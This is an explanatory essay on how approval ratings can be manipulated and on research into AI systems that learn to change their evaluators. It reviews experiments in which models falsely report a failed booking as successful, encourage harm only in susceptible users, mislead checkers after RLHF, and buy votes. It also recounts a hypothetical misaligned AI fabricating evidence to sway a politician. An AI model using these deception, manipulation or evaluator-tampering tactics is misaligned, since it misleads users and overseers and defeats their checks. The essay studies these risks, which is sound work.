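In January 2015, 86% of Russians in a survey said they supported Vladimir Putin's activities as president. To find out how many meant it, political scientists used a *list experiment*. They randomly divided people into two groups, showed one group the names of three politicians and the other the same names plus Putin's, and asked everyone how many of the people on the list they supported, but not which ones. Someone who answered "two" didn't reveal whether they supported Putin. Because the groups were otherwise alike, the difference between their average answers estimates Putin's support.

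Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, asked Russians how many politicians on a list they supported. The average was 1.11 when the list left out Putin and 1.92 when it included him, so his estimated support was 81%. They concluded that people were mostly sincere when they said they supported him.

The protection isn't perfect, because someone who supports nobody on the longer list has to answer "zero", which reveals that they don't support Putin. The researchers found little sign that this distorted the results, but they found a worse problem when they repeated the surveys after 2020. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger gaps between the two methods. The researchers also ran the experiment with the name of Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians have no obvious reason to lie about.

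| Survey | Person | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Putin | 86–88% | 79–81% | 5–9 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Castro's support shrinks by about as much as Putin's in the table, so Putin's drop alone doesn't show that about a fifth of Russians were pretending to support him. Frye and colleagues think the most likely cause is *artificial deflation*, a tendency to undercount that gets worse as the list gets longer. When they replaced the other politicians with statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level", the gap in June 2022 grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

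They also measured support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny shortly after his arrest in 2021, when supporting him was plausibly dangerous. The list experiments put his support at 15–23%, and direct questions put it at 20–22%. If undercounting affected his figure too, his real support was higher than people admitted.

Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. They also consider whether careless answers pull every estimate towards 50%, which would lower Putin's figure and raise Navalny's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the list experiment moved the businessman and Communist candidate Pavel Grudinin from 30% to 18%, further from 50%. If the size of the error differs between politicians in some unknown way, these experiments can't establish anyone's true popularity. Direct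 polls in 2024 put Putin's approval at 85–87% (IStories 2024), and it's still unclear how much of that is sincere.

### What a forecaster learns from the record

An approval forecast can be accurate without settling that question. A forecast of 84% for June 2022 would have been right, whatever Russians privately thought. If recorded approval tends to rise after governments frighten their critics, an accurate forecaster will learn to predict the rise, and an adviser that ranks options by the forecast will give them credit for frightening critics. Like Prendergast's employee, the adviser scores best by matching the verdict the approver will give.

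The sudden collapses Kuran describes wouldn't correct this. Suppose a repressive policy gets 90% approval in 49 years out of 50 and 10% in the year when people lose their fear. Its average approval is still above 88%.

The record needs more than an approval figure to show what produced it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 officials approve of a programme and 400 disapprove. Approval can rise from 60% to 75% in at least four ways:

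| What happens | Recorded approval | Approval in a perfect anonymous poll | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 critics resign and nobody replaces them | 75% | 75% | A fifth of the officials have gone |
| 200 critics refuse to answer | 75% | 75% if they refuse this poll too | The response rate falls to 80% |
| 150 critics say they approve | 75% | 60% | Open and protected answers differ |
| The programme improves and convinces 150 critics | 75% | 75% | Nothing |

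An anonymous poll can reveal false answers, but detecting resignations requires a record of who left and what they had said before. The number of approvers also helps, because it stays at 600 when critics leave. In the Boston-style example, the mayor's votes fell while the mayor's share rose. The same check would work on a learning system whose dissatisfied users quit. Turnover alone proves little, since people move to suburbs and change jobs for many reasons. It is more useful to check whether critics leave faster than supporters.

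In the Russian surveys, the share of people who agreed to take part fell from 54% in June 2021 to 43% in June 2022, while approval of Putin rose from 69% to 84%. Out of every 100 people approached, about 37 expressed approval in 2021 and 36 in 2022, while the number who took part without expressing approval fell from 17 to 7. The whole rise could therefore be due to critics who stopped answering. But in November 2020 only 45% took part and approval was 63%, so low participation doesn't automatically produce high approval. Frye and colleagues think Putin's support really increased after the invasion of Ukraine.

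A gap between open and protected answers is the most direct sign of falsification, provided that researchers also run the test on a figure like Castro. A list experiment needs many respondents, however. With about 1,600, Frye and colleagues' estimates for Putin were still uncertain by about ten points either way, so the method is useless for a cabinet or a nine-member board. A better check for a group that small is to collect written opinions before and after the leader speaks. If the opinions move towards the leader's view without new evidence from the leader, the members are probably reporting what the leader wants to hear.

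## Controlling what the approver later sees

An approver who feels free to say no may still approve of a failure if they believe it was a success. Plan C in the vaccine example depended on this, because the programme's managers wrote the official results.

A path of several steps leads from a result to a verdict. Something happens, somebody measures it, somebody chooses which measurements to pass on, somebody explains them, and the president forms a belief. A decision can change the verdict at any of these points while the same person stays president:

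- Events: a plan can bring the benefits forward and push the costs past the review date, for instance by skipping a safety study whose absence will matter only in year five.
- Measurement: the health ministry can count a dose as delivered when it leaves the factory instead of when a nurse injects it.
- Selection: an office can send the president only the regional reports that look best.
- Explanation: officials can credit the vaccine with a fall in infections that began before anyone received it.
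- Belief: a trusted aide can spend two years telling the president how well the programme is going, so that the results hardly matter when they arrive.

Postponing the costs at least changes what has happened by the review date. The other interventions change only what the president thinks has happened.

### A good result and a good picture

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines in detail the problem raised by the earlier example, in which a thief takes a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera. In the paper, an AI runs a secure building called the SmartVault, which has too many moving parts for its owner to follow. One model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI carries out the actions whose video scores best.

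One sequence of actions might keep the thief out, while another lets somebody swap the diamond for a fake. If both end with the same picture of a diamond on its pedestal, the AI's prediction is correct in both cases and they get the same score, which gives the AI no reason to choose the one that protects the diamond. The president's adviser has the same problem because it predicts the verdict that follows from the picture.

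The prediction model must somehow account for the tampering, or it would predict the wrong video. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to ask it whether the camera will show what is really happening. If its answers were honest, people could reject every plan that got a "no", even without understanding how the tampering worked.

Training a model to answer honestly is hard because people can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. That training could produce either a *direct translator*, which reports what the prediction model has inferred, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever the person is right, so nobody can tell from easy cases which one the training has produced. They differ when the person is fooled, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer. If some of the training answers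 are wrong because people made mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

Which question the president asks also matters. Suppose plan C's managers would report success whatever happened. The adviser could then predict the president's verdict without knowing whether the vaccine works, but it would need to know that the reports don't depend on the results. The president would therefore learn more by asking "Will the official results be accurate?" than by asking "Will the vaccine work?"

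Another obvious remedy is to install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera, and owners who have to keep adding cameras to protect a diamond from their own security system are in a dangerous position. In a government, more cameras may also fail simply because somebody chooses which pictures the president sees.

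### Selecting true evidence

False evidence and selected evidence need different checks. If the managers invent a trial result, an auditor can compare it with the records. But an office can also mislead the president by choosing which true statements to report.

Suppose ten regions audit the vaccine programme honestly. Each audit is favourable with probability 0.7 if the programme is good and 0.4 if it is bad. The president initially thinks good and bad are equally likely, then reads three favourable audits. If the president takes these for a random sample, the odds that the programme is good rise by a factor of (0.7 / 0.4)³ ≈ 5.4, to a probability of 84%.

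If the office picked the three best audits out of ten, they are very weak evidence. A good programme would almost always produce at least three favourable audits, but a bad one would do so 83% of the time. A president who knew how the office had chosen the audits should raise the probability that the programme is good only to 55%.

Ordering more audits would make this worse if the same office still chose which three to show. A bad programme gets at least three favourable audits 32% of the time with five audits, and more than 99% of the time with twenty. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the three shown. The president needs to know how many audits there were, or to have someone name the three regions before the results come in.

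### What happens when people get another source of news

The spread of mobile internet shows how much approval can depend on what people can find out. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps of third-generation (3G) networks, the first that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. Between 2008 and 2017, 3G reached another 39% of the average region's population. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) compares the effect on approval to that of a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment.

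Worse government performance probably doesn't explain why approval fell where 3G arrived. Approval didn't start falling before the network arrived. Frequent lightning slows the building of networks, and the researchers got a similar result when they used lightning to predict where 3G would spread. The older 2G networks, which carry calls and texts but hardly any web browsing, didn't lower approval. 3G also didn't change people's confidence in the local police, whose work they can see without the internet.

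Approval didn't fall where governments censored the internet, even though 3G brought more people online there too. It fell most where governments controlled newspapers and television but left the internet free. In the eight least corrupt countries, which include Denmark, Japan and the United Kingdom, approval rose. This fits the idea that people corrected their opinions upward or downward depending on the news.

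The evidence on censorship is weaker than the evidence on 3G, because countries that censor the internet differ from others in many ways. Guriev and colleagues also couldn't test how much false news contributed. It may have played some part, because populists were the only opposition parties in Europe to gain votes from 3G, and better information about the government doesn't fully explain why the others didn't.

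An adviser that learned from these records would expect a new mobile network to lower a corrupt government's approval unless the government censored the network. It would then rank building a censored network above building a free one, although the government would be equally corrupt either way.

### Rulers who manage information

Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that many dictators now rely on managing information instead of mass repression. These rulers convince the public that they are competent by spreading propaganda and by silencing the well-informed elite, either through censorship or by buying their support.

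In Guriev and Treisman's mathematical model in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an incompetent dictator can stay in power as long as economic shocks aren't too large. The dictator's reputation for competence may even grow while living standards fall. Censorship and co-optation can replace each other, presumably because there is little need to censor people whose silence the dictator has already bought. Either one makes propaganda more useful. A dictator who relies on censorship spends relatively more on both censorship and propaganda in hard times, so the public's information is least accurate then.

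Guriev and Treisman (2019) compared countries in *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders* and found that covert censorship goes with higher approval in autocracies, but that ratings fall when citizens recognise the censorship. Hidden censorship may not be what makes these rulers popular, since a popular ruler may find it easier to censor unnoticed. Polls in autocracies may also include people who are afraid to answer honestly. Guriev and Treisman found that economic performance matters in autocracies too, so managed information doesn't fully replace results. But if the pattern is causal, an adviser that maximises approval would favour the censorship people are least likely to notice.

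Argentina's government altered its measurement of inflation, and people noticed. In early 2007, it replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics office. For years afterwards, official inflation stayed at around 10% a year, while private economists' estimates and an index built from supermarket websites showed 20% or more. The government fined economists who published their own estimates. In 2013, the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over the quality of its figures.

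The public mostly wasn't fooled. In surveys, households expected much higher inflation than the official figures implied. The economists Alberto Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that people corrected for the bias in the official figure rather than believing it or ignoring it. For example, someone who thought true inflation was twice the official rate could take an official rise from 10% to 11% to mean a true rise from 20% to 22%. The false figures still reduced what the government owed, because it had issued bonds whose payments depended on the official index.

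Argentines could check the inflation figure every time they went shopping. Hardly anyone can check a vaccine this way, since a person who stays healthy doesn't know whether they would have fallen ill without it. The Argentine case is therefore much less reassuring about a vaccine programme whose managers write up its results than about inflation figures.

### How far a chatbot can move an opinion

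An AI can also change what people believe by talking to them. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments by David Rand and colleagues in which chatbots promoted political candidates. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later.

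In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a larger British study that Rand also worked on, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people talk to chatbots about 707 political issues. In a follow-up on one of the models, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month. Chatbots told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. In the most persuasive set-ups, chatbots made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

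The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive. As Rand points out, accurate claims, like the three favourable audits, can also mislead by leaving things out.

One part of the British study closely resembles an approval-predicting adviser. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. For the open-source models, choosing replies this way raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for less accuracy.

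*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) pitted several models against 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as debaters who had practised against it, its advantage over them disappeared. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought the other side had made things up had almost no relation to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

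But most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation just after a decision would therefore have little effect on a verdict two years later, but one shortly before the review could have much more.

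In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI which opinion to promote. The experiments show that AI can change beliefs, but not that an AI adviser would choose to do so if it were told only to find the plan with the highest predicted approval. The participants had also agreed to take part, and in the candidate experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A president reviewing their own decision may want to believe that it went well, which would make persuasion easier, but may also know more than a typical voter. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over humans was slightly smaller with people who already knew more about the issue.

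### If persuasion becomes cheap

Leaders who can change opinions cheaply may start doing so before they need to. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that learns in each period which of two policies it wants, and can adopt that policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to change public opinion, and large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. The model works the same way whether the elite wants what is good for the public or only for itself.

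In an invented example, 80% of the public supports the policy the elite wants today, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy in the next and last period. Getting its way in a period is worth 350 units to the elite, and moving opinion by *x* percentage points costs *x*² units. Moving support from 80% to 50% would cost 900 units, so the elite does not try to change opinion.

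If AI cuts the cost to *x*²/4, the same change costs 225, which is worth paying if the elite's wishes change. Waiting until then has an expected cost of half of 225, or 112.5. Lowering support to 70% at once costs 25 now, with an even chance of another 100 later, for an expected total of 75. The elite therefore pays to weaken support for a policy it currently agrees with.

Kunievsky defines polarization as how close the public is to an even split. With a single elite, opinion either stays where it is or moves towards an even split, and better persuasion technology speeds up this "polarization pull". When two opposed elites take turns in power, polarization may rise or fall. A divided public is easy for either side to win over, so each may try to move opinion to where the other would find it hard to reverse, which can leave the public less divided.

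In the model, opinions stay where the elite puts them until somebody moves them again. The 2026 experiments suggest that they mostly drift back within a year, which would make it much less worthwhile to shape opinion early. Easy persuasion could produce a divided public or a nearly unanimous one, depending on the persuader's goal. A leader whose adviser maximises approval of a past decision would want support as close to 100% as possible, rather than near 50%.

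### A trusted adviser's influence on the leader

In the two years before the review, the adviser might also summarise the president's reports, draft replies and prepare briefings. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) argues that an AI in this position could get a leader to believe something false without being an exceptional debater, because the leader would trust it after it had been right so often and it would control much of what the leader saw.

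The post describes a hypothetical AI that wants a politician to distrust a longtime human adviser. The politician has already learned to listen to the AI, because ignoring one of its warnings about an infrastructure bill led to $40 million of emergency repairs. The AI openly accuses the adviser. Over the next month, a remark from the chief of staff, a think-tank report and many emails from constituents all seem to support the accusation, but much of this evidence comes from the AI. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

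The post's author answers three objections:

- Governments may be slow to adopt AI. The author replies that they are already adopting it quickly, and cites the American defence secretary's plan to put leading models on every military network.
- People resist beliefs that don't suit them. The author replies that an AI's general usefulness gives people a reason to trust it on almost any subject.
- Somebody will expose the lie. The author replies that people often hold on to false beliefs when others correct them, and that an AI that filters a leader's information may never pass the correction on. A rival AI could expose the lie, but it might collude or might not be in a position to notice.

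A commenter made the better objection that human technical advisers are often biased too, for example by exaggerating the threats in their own field, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar trouble, unless events became too complicated for leaders to follow even with help from advisers on opposing sides. The author answered that human advisers rarely influence everyone around a leader, and that leaders have so far done most of the checking themselves. The two disagreed less once it was clear that the author meant AIs that outperform people at every job done remotely. The commenter agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to such systems, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for that problem.

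Nobody has tested the argument directly. Another commenter predicted that an AI could completely change someone's feelings about a topic in three months, but offered no evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects they measured in 2026. The post also assumes the AI is already trying to make people believe something false, so it doesn't show that an adviser that predicts approval would start doing so.

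The president's deference to the adviser could cause trouble even if the adviser never lied. In the vaccine example, the plan most likely to work scored 61.5%, and a plan with a 0.4 chance of success scored 48% if it did not interfere with the election or the reports. Suppose the president adopts the adviser's opinion 90% of the time, and the adviser speaks well of whichever plan the president chose. The scores become 96.15% and 94.8%, so the better plan's lead shrinks from 13.5 points to 1.35. The adviser still recommends the better plan, but a slight advantage in the election could now reverse the ranking. The adviser's forecasts would also look excellent, because the president would usually be repeating the adviser's opinion.

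## Experiments on learning systems that change their evaluators

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments were instructed to persuade people. In simulations, systems whose only reward is people's reactions often change people without being instructed to. The evidence from real evaluators shows only that training can make a language model better at misleading the people who judge it.

This behaviour can arise in three ways. A system may work out in advance that people will react better if it changes them. Training may reinforce whatever earned good reactions, without any planning by the system. Or somebody may run many systems and keep those with the best scores.

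Most of the experiments date from before 2025 and used systems far weaker than today's.

### Users who leave

A system can drive away its critics without planning to or being rewarded for it. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied a service that keeps retraining its model on the people who still use it. Users who get more errors are more likely to quit. The next model learns from fewer people like them, so it serves those who remain worse, and more of them quit.

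In one simulation, two groups of equal size started with similarly accurate service. Chance made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the other. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

The average error among the remaining users can fall while this happens. In the simulation, 1,000 new users from each group arrive every round, and a user's chance of leaving equals the error rate for their group. If a model makes errors 10% of the time for both groups, each group settles at 10,000 users and the average error is 10%. If another model makes errors 2% of the time for one group and 50% for the other, the first group settles at 50,000 users and the second at 2,000. The average error among current users is then 3.8%, although newcomers face an average of 26%.

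The total number of users rises from 20,000 to 52,000 because newcomers keep arriving and the well-served ones stay. Counting satisfied users therefore wouldn't reveal the problem here, though a similar count can expose resignations from a fixed body of officials. Detecting the problem requires counting departures separately for each group.

Hashimoto and colleagues also collected 1,000 responses from paid online workers, who retyped tweets in African-American or standard American English using an autocomplete system. The workers rated the system and said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers simulated the resulting departures. A training method that gives more weight to badly served examples raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. It slightly lowered both for standard English. The method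 doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) found that such gaps between groups can grow under fairly mild conditions.

### Keeping the learners that score best

Krueger and colleagues tested in 2020 whether a learner would accept a lower score now to make its future task easier. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, playing against its previous choice. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a whole point in the next. The designers wanted the agent to consider only the current round and so always defect, and ordinary learners almost always did.

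The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many agents at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often cooperated, although each agent's own training still counted only the current round. The outer loop had selected agents that were benefiting from their earlier sacrifices, so no individual agent had to plan.

Part of the effect came from a correlation. An agent that cooperates in one round probably cooperated in the previous one, so cooperation tends to coincide with the reward for earlier cooperation. Even without an outer loop, one simple learner treated this correlation as causal, much as someone might misread a conditional forecast as a causal one. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

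Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefits of one learner's sacrifices go to the next learner. In the small tests, this mostly reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary learners, though in some set-ups agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work well in a toy news recommender. In this simulation, users became more interested in whatever topic they saw and used the service less if it didn't interest them, so their interests and the mix of users would have changed under any recommender. With the outer loop, accuracy improved sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those with the outer loop also caused more change than equally accurate ones without it.

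A government that keeps the advisers with the best approval records is also running an outer loop. It could copy context swapping by rotating advisers between ministries, but the recommender result is a reason not to rely on this.

### Recommenders that change what users want

Recommenders can also learn to change users if their training rewards them for clicks over a long period. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed, based on research about social media, that seeing articles from the other side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own.

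The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what left-wing users liked. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half, these users were more left-wing, and it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it left centrists alone because the simulation included no way to polarise them.

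Showing a user articles they are less likely to click on can increase total clicks if it changes their preferences. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so 30 left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. The simulation caps the chance of a click at 75%. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach that cap, showing them first would raise the total to about 17 clicks.

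The recommender had no model of polarisation to reason with, although its strategy looks planned. Training on whole sessions reinforced the sequence. A much simpler recommender, which chose sources at random for a third of the session and then kept to the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Yet the trained recommender learned to polarise users every time the researchers repeated the training, so developers can't assume that a system will manipulate people only when it has no harmless way to score well.

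In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured the harm from shifting users' preferences by judging the same recommendations against different versions of those preferences. They compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained for long-term engagement. They also trained a long-term recommender whose objective gave equal weight to users' current preferences, their initial ones, and the "natural" ones they would have developed if they had seen random content.

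| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three objectives | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender scored highest when judged by its users' later preferences and lowest when judged by their original ones. The combined objective prevented most of this but lowered the score based on current preferences by 30%.

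Because a company can't observe its users' preferences directly, the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one's score under users' initial preferences, at 1.28 instead of −0.08. An auditor who relied on such a model might notice that one recommender was worse than another without realising how bad it was.

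These simulated users were easier to satisfy once their preferences had shifted in certain directions, and the researchers chose the set-up so that long-term training would exploit this. The result therefore shows what happens when training can exploit such shifts, but it doesn't measure how often real recommenders can do so. In a 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for AI systems that can influence preferences. All eight either risked allowing unwanted influence or were too cautious to be practical.

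### Language models that treat susceptible users differently

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

In one exercise, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave worse ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. This is a belief effect because the rating improved only when the user didn't know what had happened.

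Another experiment is closer to the case of the president's adviser because the model could change the user's life before the user rated it. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave the model higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and push users towards trying it. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

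They also simulated people asking a chatbot therapist for support. Only 2% of the users would reward it for encouraging something harmful, such as drug abuse. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. An auditor who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing none of the susceptible users. An adviser could similarly mislead only the ministers who never check the advice they get, and be honest with most of the cabinet.

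Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of it, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking exercise the trained model stopped lying and talked users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

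Training pressure produced the behaviour in conversations of only one or two exchanges. When the researchers let the therapy model write out its reasoning, it sometimes described manipulating a user, and nearly always presented this as being for the user's own good. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these descriptions suggest planning but don't establish it.

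Real people can be misled in a similar way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. Ordinary training on human feedback made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's false positive rate, or how often they accepted wrong answers, rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. Training pressure again explains the result, which the developers hadn't intended. The evaluators were the same kind of people throughout, with the same standards.

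### What experiments since 2025 have added

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on the reactions of simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election task, the version of Meta's Llama model trained with the most detailed feedback won about 55% of its contests against the untrained version. The share of its campaign messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, although it was instructed to be truthful.

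The trade-off wasn't universal, since on social media the trained Llama models produced less disinformation than the original. El and Zou tested only the sales results on real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions 56% of the time. The changes came from training the models on messages that most of the audience had preferred. The audience's changed beliefs didn't carry over into later rounds, so the models couldn't gain by changing those beliefs in advance.

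In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Seyedin, Yun and colleagues had language models elect a manager. Five agents decided how much to contribute to a common fund, and the manager could reward or punish them. Every five rounds, the agents voted on whether to keep the manager. Claude and Qwen offered private deals even when the job carried no salary. When it did, they made more offers, three model families that had made none began to, and only GPT-4o made none.

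Buying votes raises recorded support without changing what voters think of the manager, so it is a reporting effect. The researchers hadn't trained the models to buy votes, so planning is a more likely explanation here than in the earlier experiments. But they instructed the agents to maximise their own earnings and mentioned that candidates could send private deals. Voters got little from the deals, because only 18% of the traceable ones were fulfilled.

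Groups whose members were all the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48. These results aren't good evidence of entrenchment, because the challengers split the vote and the manager could vote too. With five voters, a manager can win with two votes if three challengers get one each. The researchers also ran each set-up only five times, with models that are no longer the strongest available.

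Some agents can also change who belongs to the group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language models managing a shared resource wrote their own rules and could exile members. They sometimes sacrificed others or themselves while expressing ethical concern. How readily they did so depended on how scarce the resource was and on one sentence of framing. They removed members to help the group survive rather than to get rid of critics.

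A majority can also keep approving of a government that harms everyone else. In *LLM Economist* (2025), three simulated workers elected one of themselves each year to set taxes. Two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. But with 100 agents, the leadership changed almost every year.

The system in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) most resembles an approval-maximising adviser. A language model chose messages to send to a simulated population, aiming for the largest expected increase in cooperation. Without constraints, it readily chose intense, frightening messages, sent in bursts to the best-connected members. It chose them because they worked, so the behaviour came from searching for a high predicted score when making each decision. But the score measured cooperation, not approval of the model's own past choices.

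*GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI policy analysis, includes a pilot that predicts whether a government will adopt a measure. Simulated interest groups state their views, and an AI playing the government weights them by electoral power. The benchmark also assesses whether the measure would work, so a popular but useless policy doesn't automatically get a high overall score. But the pilot doesn't predict what anyone will think of the measure years later.

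An adviser that wanted to change beliefs would also have to predict its own influence, which current models do only moderately well. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured how people's beliefs changed in 1,035 conversations with language models. The best models' predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, explaining roughly 9–25% of the variation. The manipulative strategies that other models detected in the conversations had little relation to how far beliefs moved, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how much an adviser has changed its approver's beliefs.

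Current training gives models little reason to change the judgments people will make much later. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) says that existing methods reward only immediate preferences and ignore how those preferences may deteriorate over time. It recommends collecting longer-term measurements and using them in training. But simply rewarding users' later satisfaction would also reward making them easier to satisfy.

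### The smallest direct test

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a language model recommends policies to a leader based on predicted approval, and those policies can change who judges them or what that person sees. Researchers could base one on Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering, which compares what a system learns to do with what it would have learned from the same training if its actions couldn't change people's preferences.

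Researchers could build two simulated governments with the same vaccine problem. In the first, a plan can affect the next election, the official reports and the safety of critics. In the second, a coin toss decides the election, independent auditors write the reports and a secret ballot protects critics. The adviser writes its own plans in both, because choosing a bad plan from a list might only show that it can calculate which one scores highest. Judges who don't know which government a plan was written for then record whether it would change the approver and how likely the vaccine is to work.

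If such plans were more common in the first government, that would show that the adviser was responding to the opportunity. To detect a rise from 10% of plans to 30%, the researchers would need about 60 independent plans from each government.

They could find the cause by running the comparison in three ways:

- Planning: explain each government's rules to an untrained adviser and ask for the plan with the highest predicted approval.
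- Training pressure: train one copy of the adviser in each government on the recorded verdicts, without explaining the rules.
- Selection: give many untrained advisers slightly different instructions, again without explaining the rules, and keep those with the best approval records in each government.

The test would take few resources and would show whether a given model, when it has the opportunity, raises its measured approval by changing who evaluates it or what they believe. How often such opportunities arise in a real government would need separate study.

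### Rewards from a future controller

All these systems responded to scores that somebody gave them during the experiment. An AI that wanted reward for its own sake might also respond to people who can't reward it yet. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this possibility in 2026. So far there are arguments about it but no experimental evidence.

Suppose an AI expects a reward of 1 from its developer for honest advice. An opposition party promises it a reward of 10, given once the party takes power, for advice that helps the party win. If the party has a 5% chance of winning whatever the AI does, the expected reward from the party is only 0.5. But if the AI's help raises that chance to 15%, the expected reward is 1.5, and the AI does better by helping to install the people who will reward it.

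A party's promise of reward can influence an AI in this way only if the AI cares about reward no matter who gives it or when, and trusts the party to deliver it. Training may not produce such an AI. A reward that arrives after training ends can't have reinforced anything the AI learned, so the AI may care only about the kind of reward it received in training. Developers could also offer more reward than the party does, or keep the AI from hearing about such promises.

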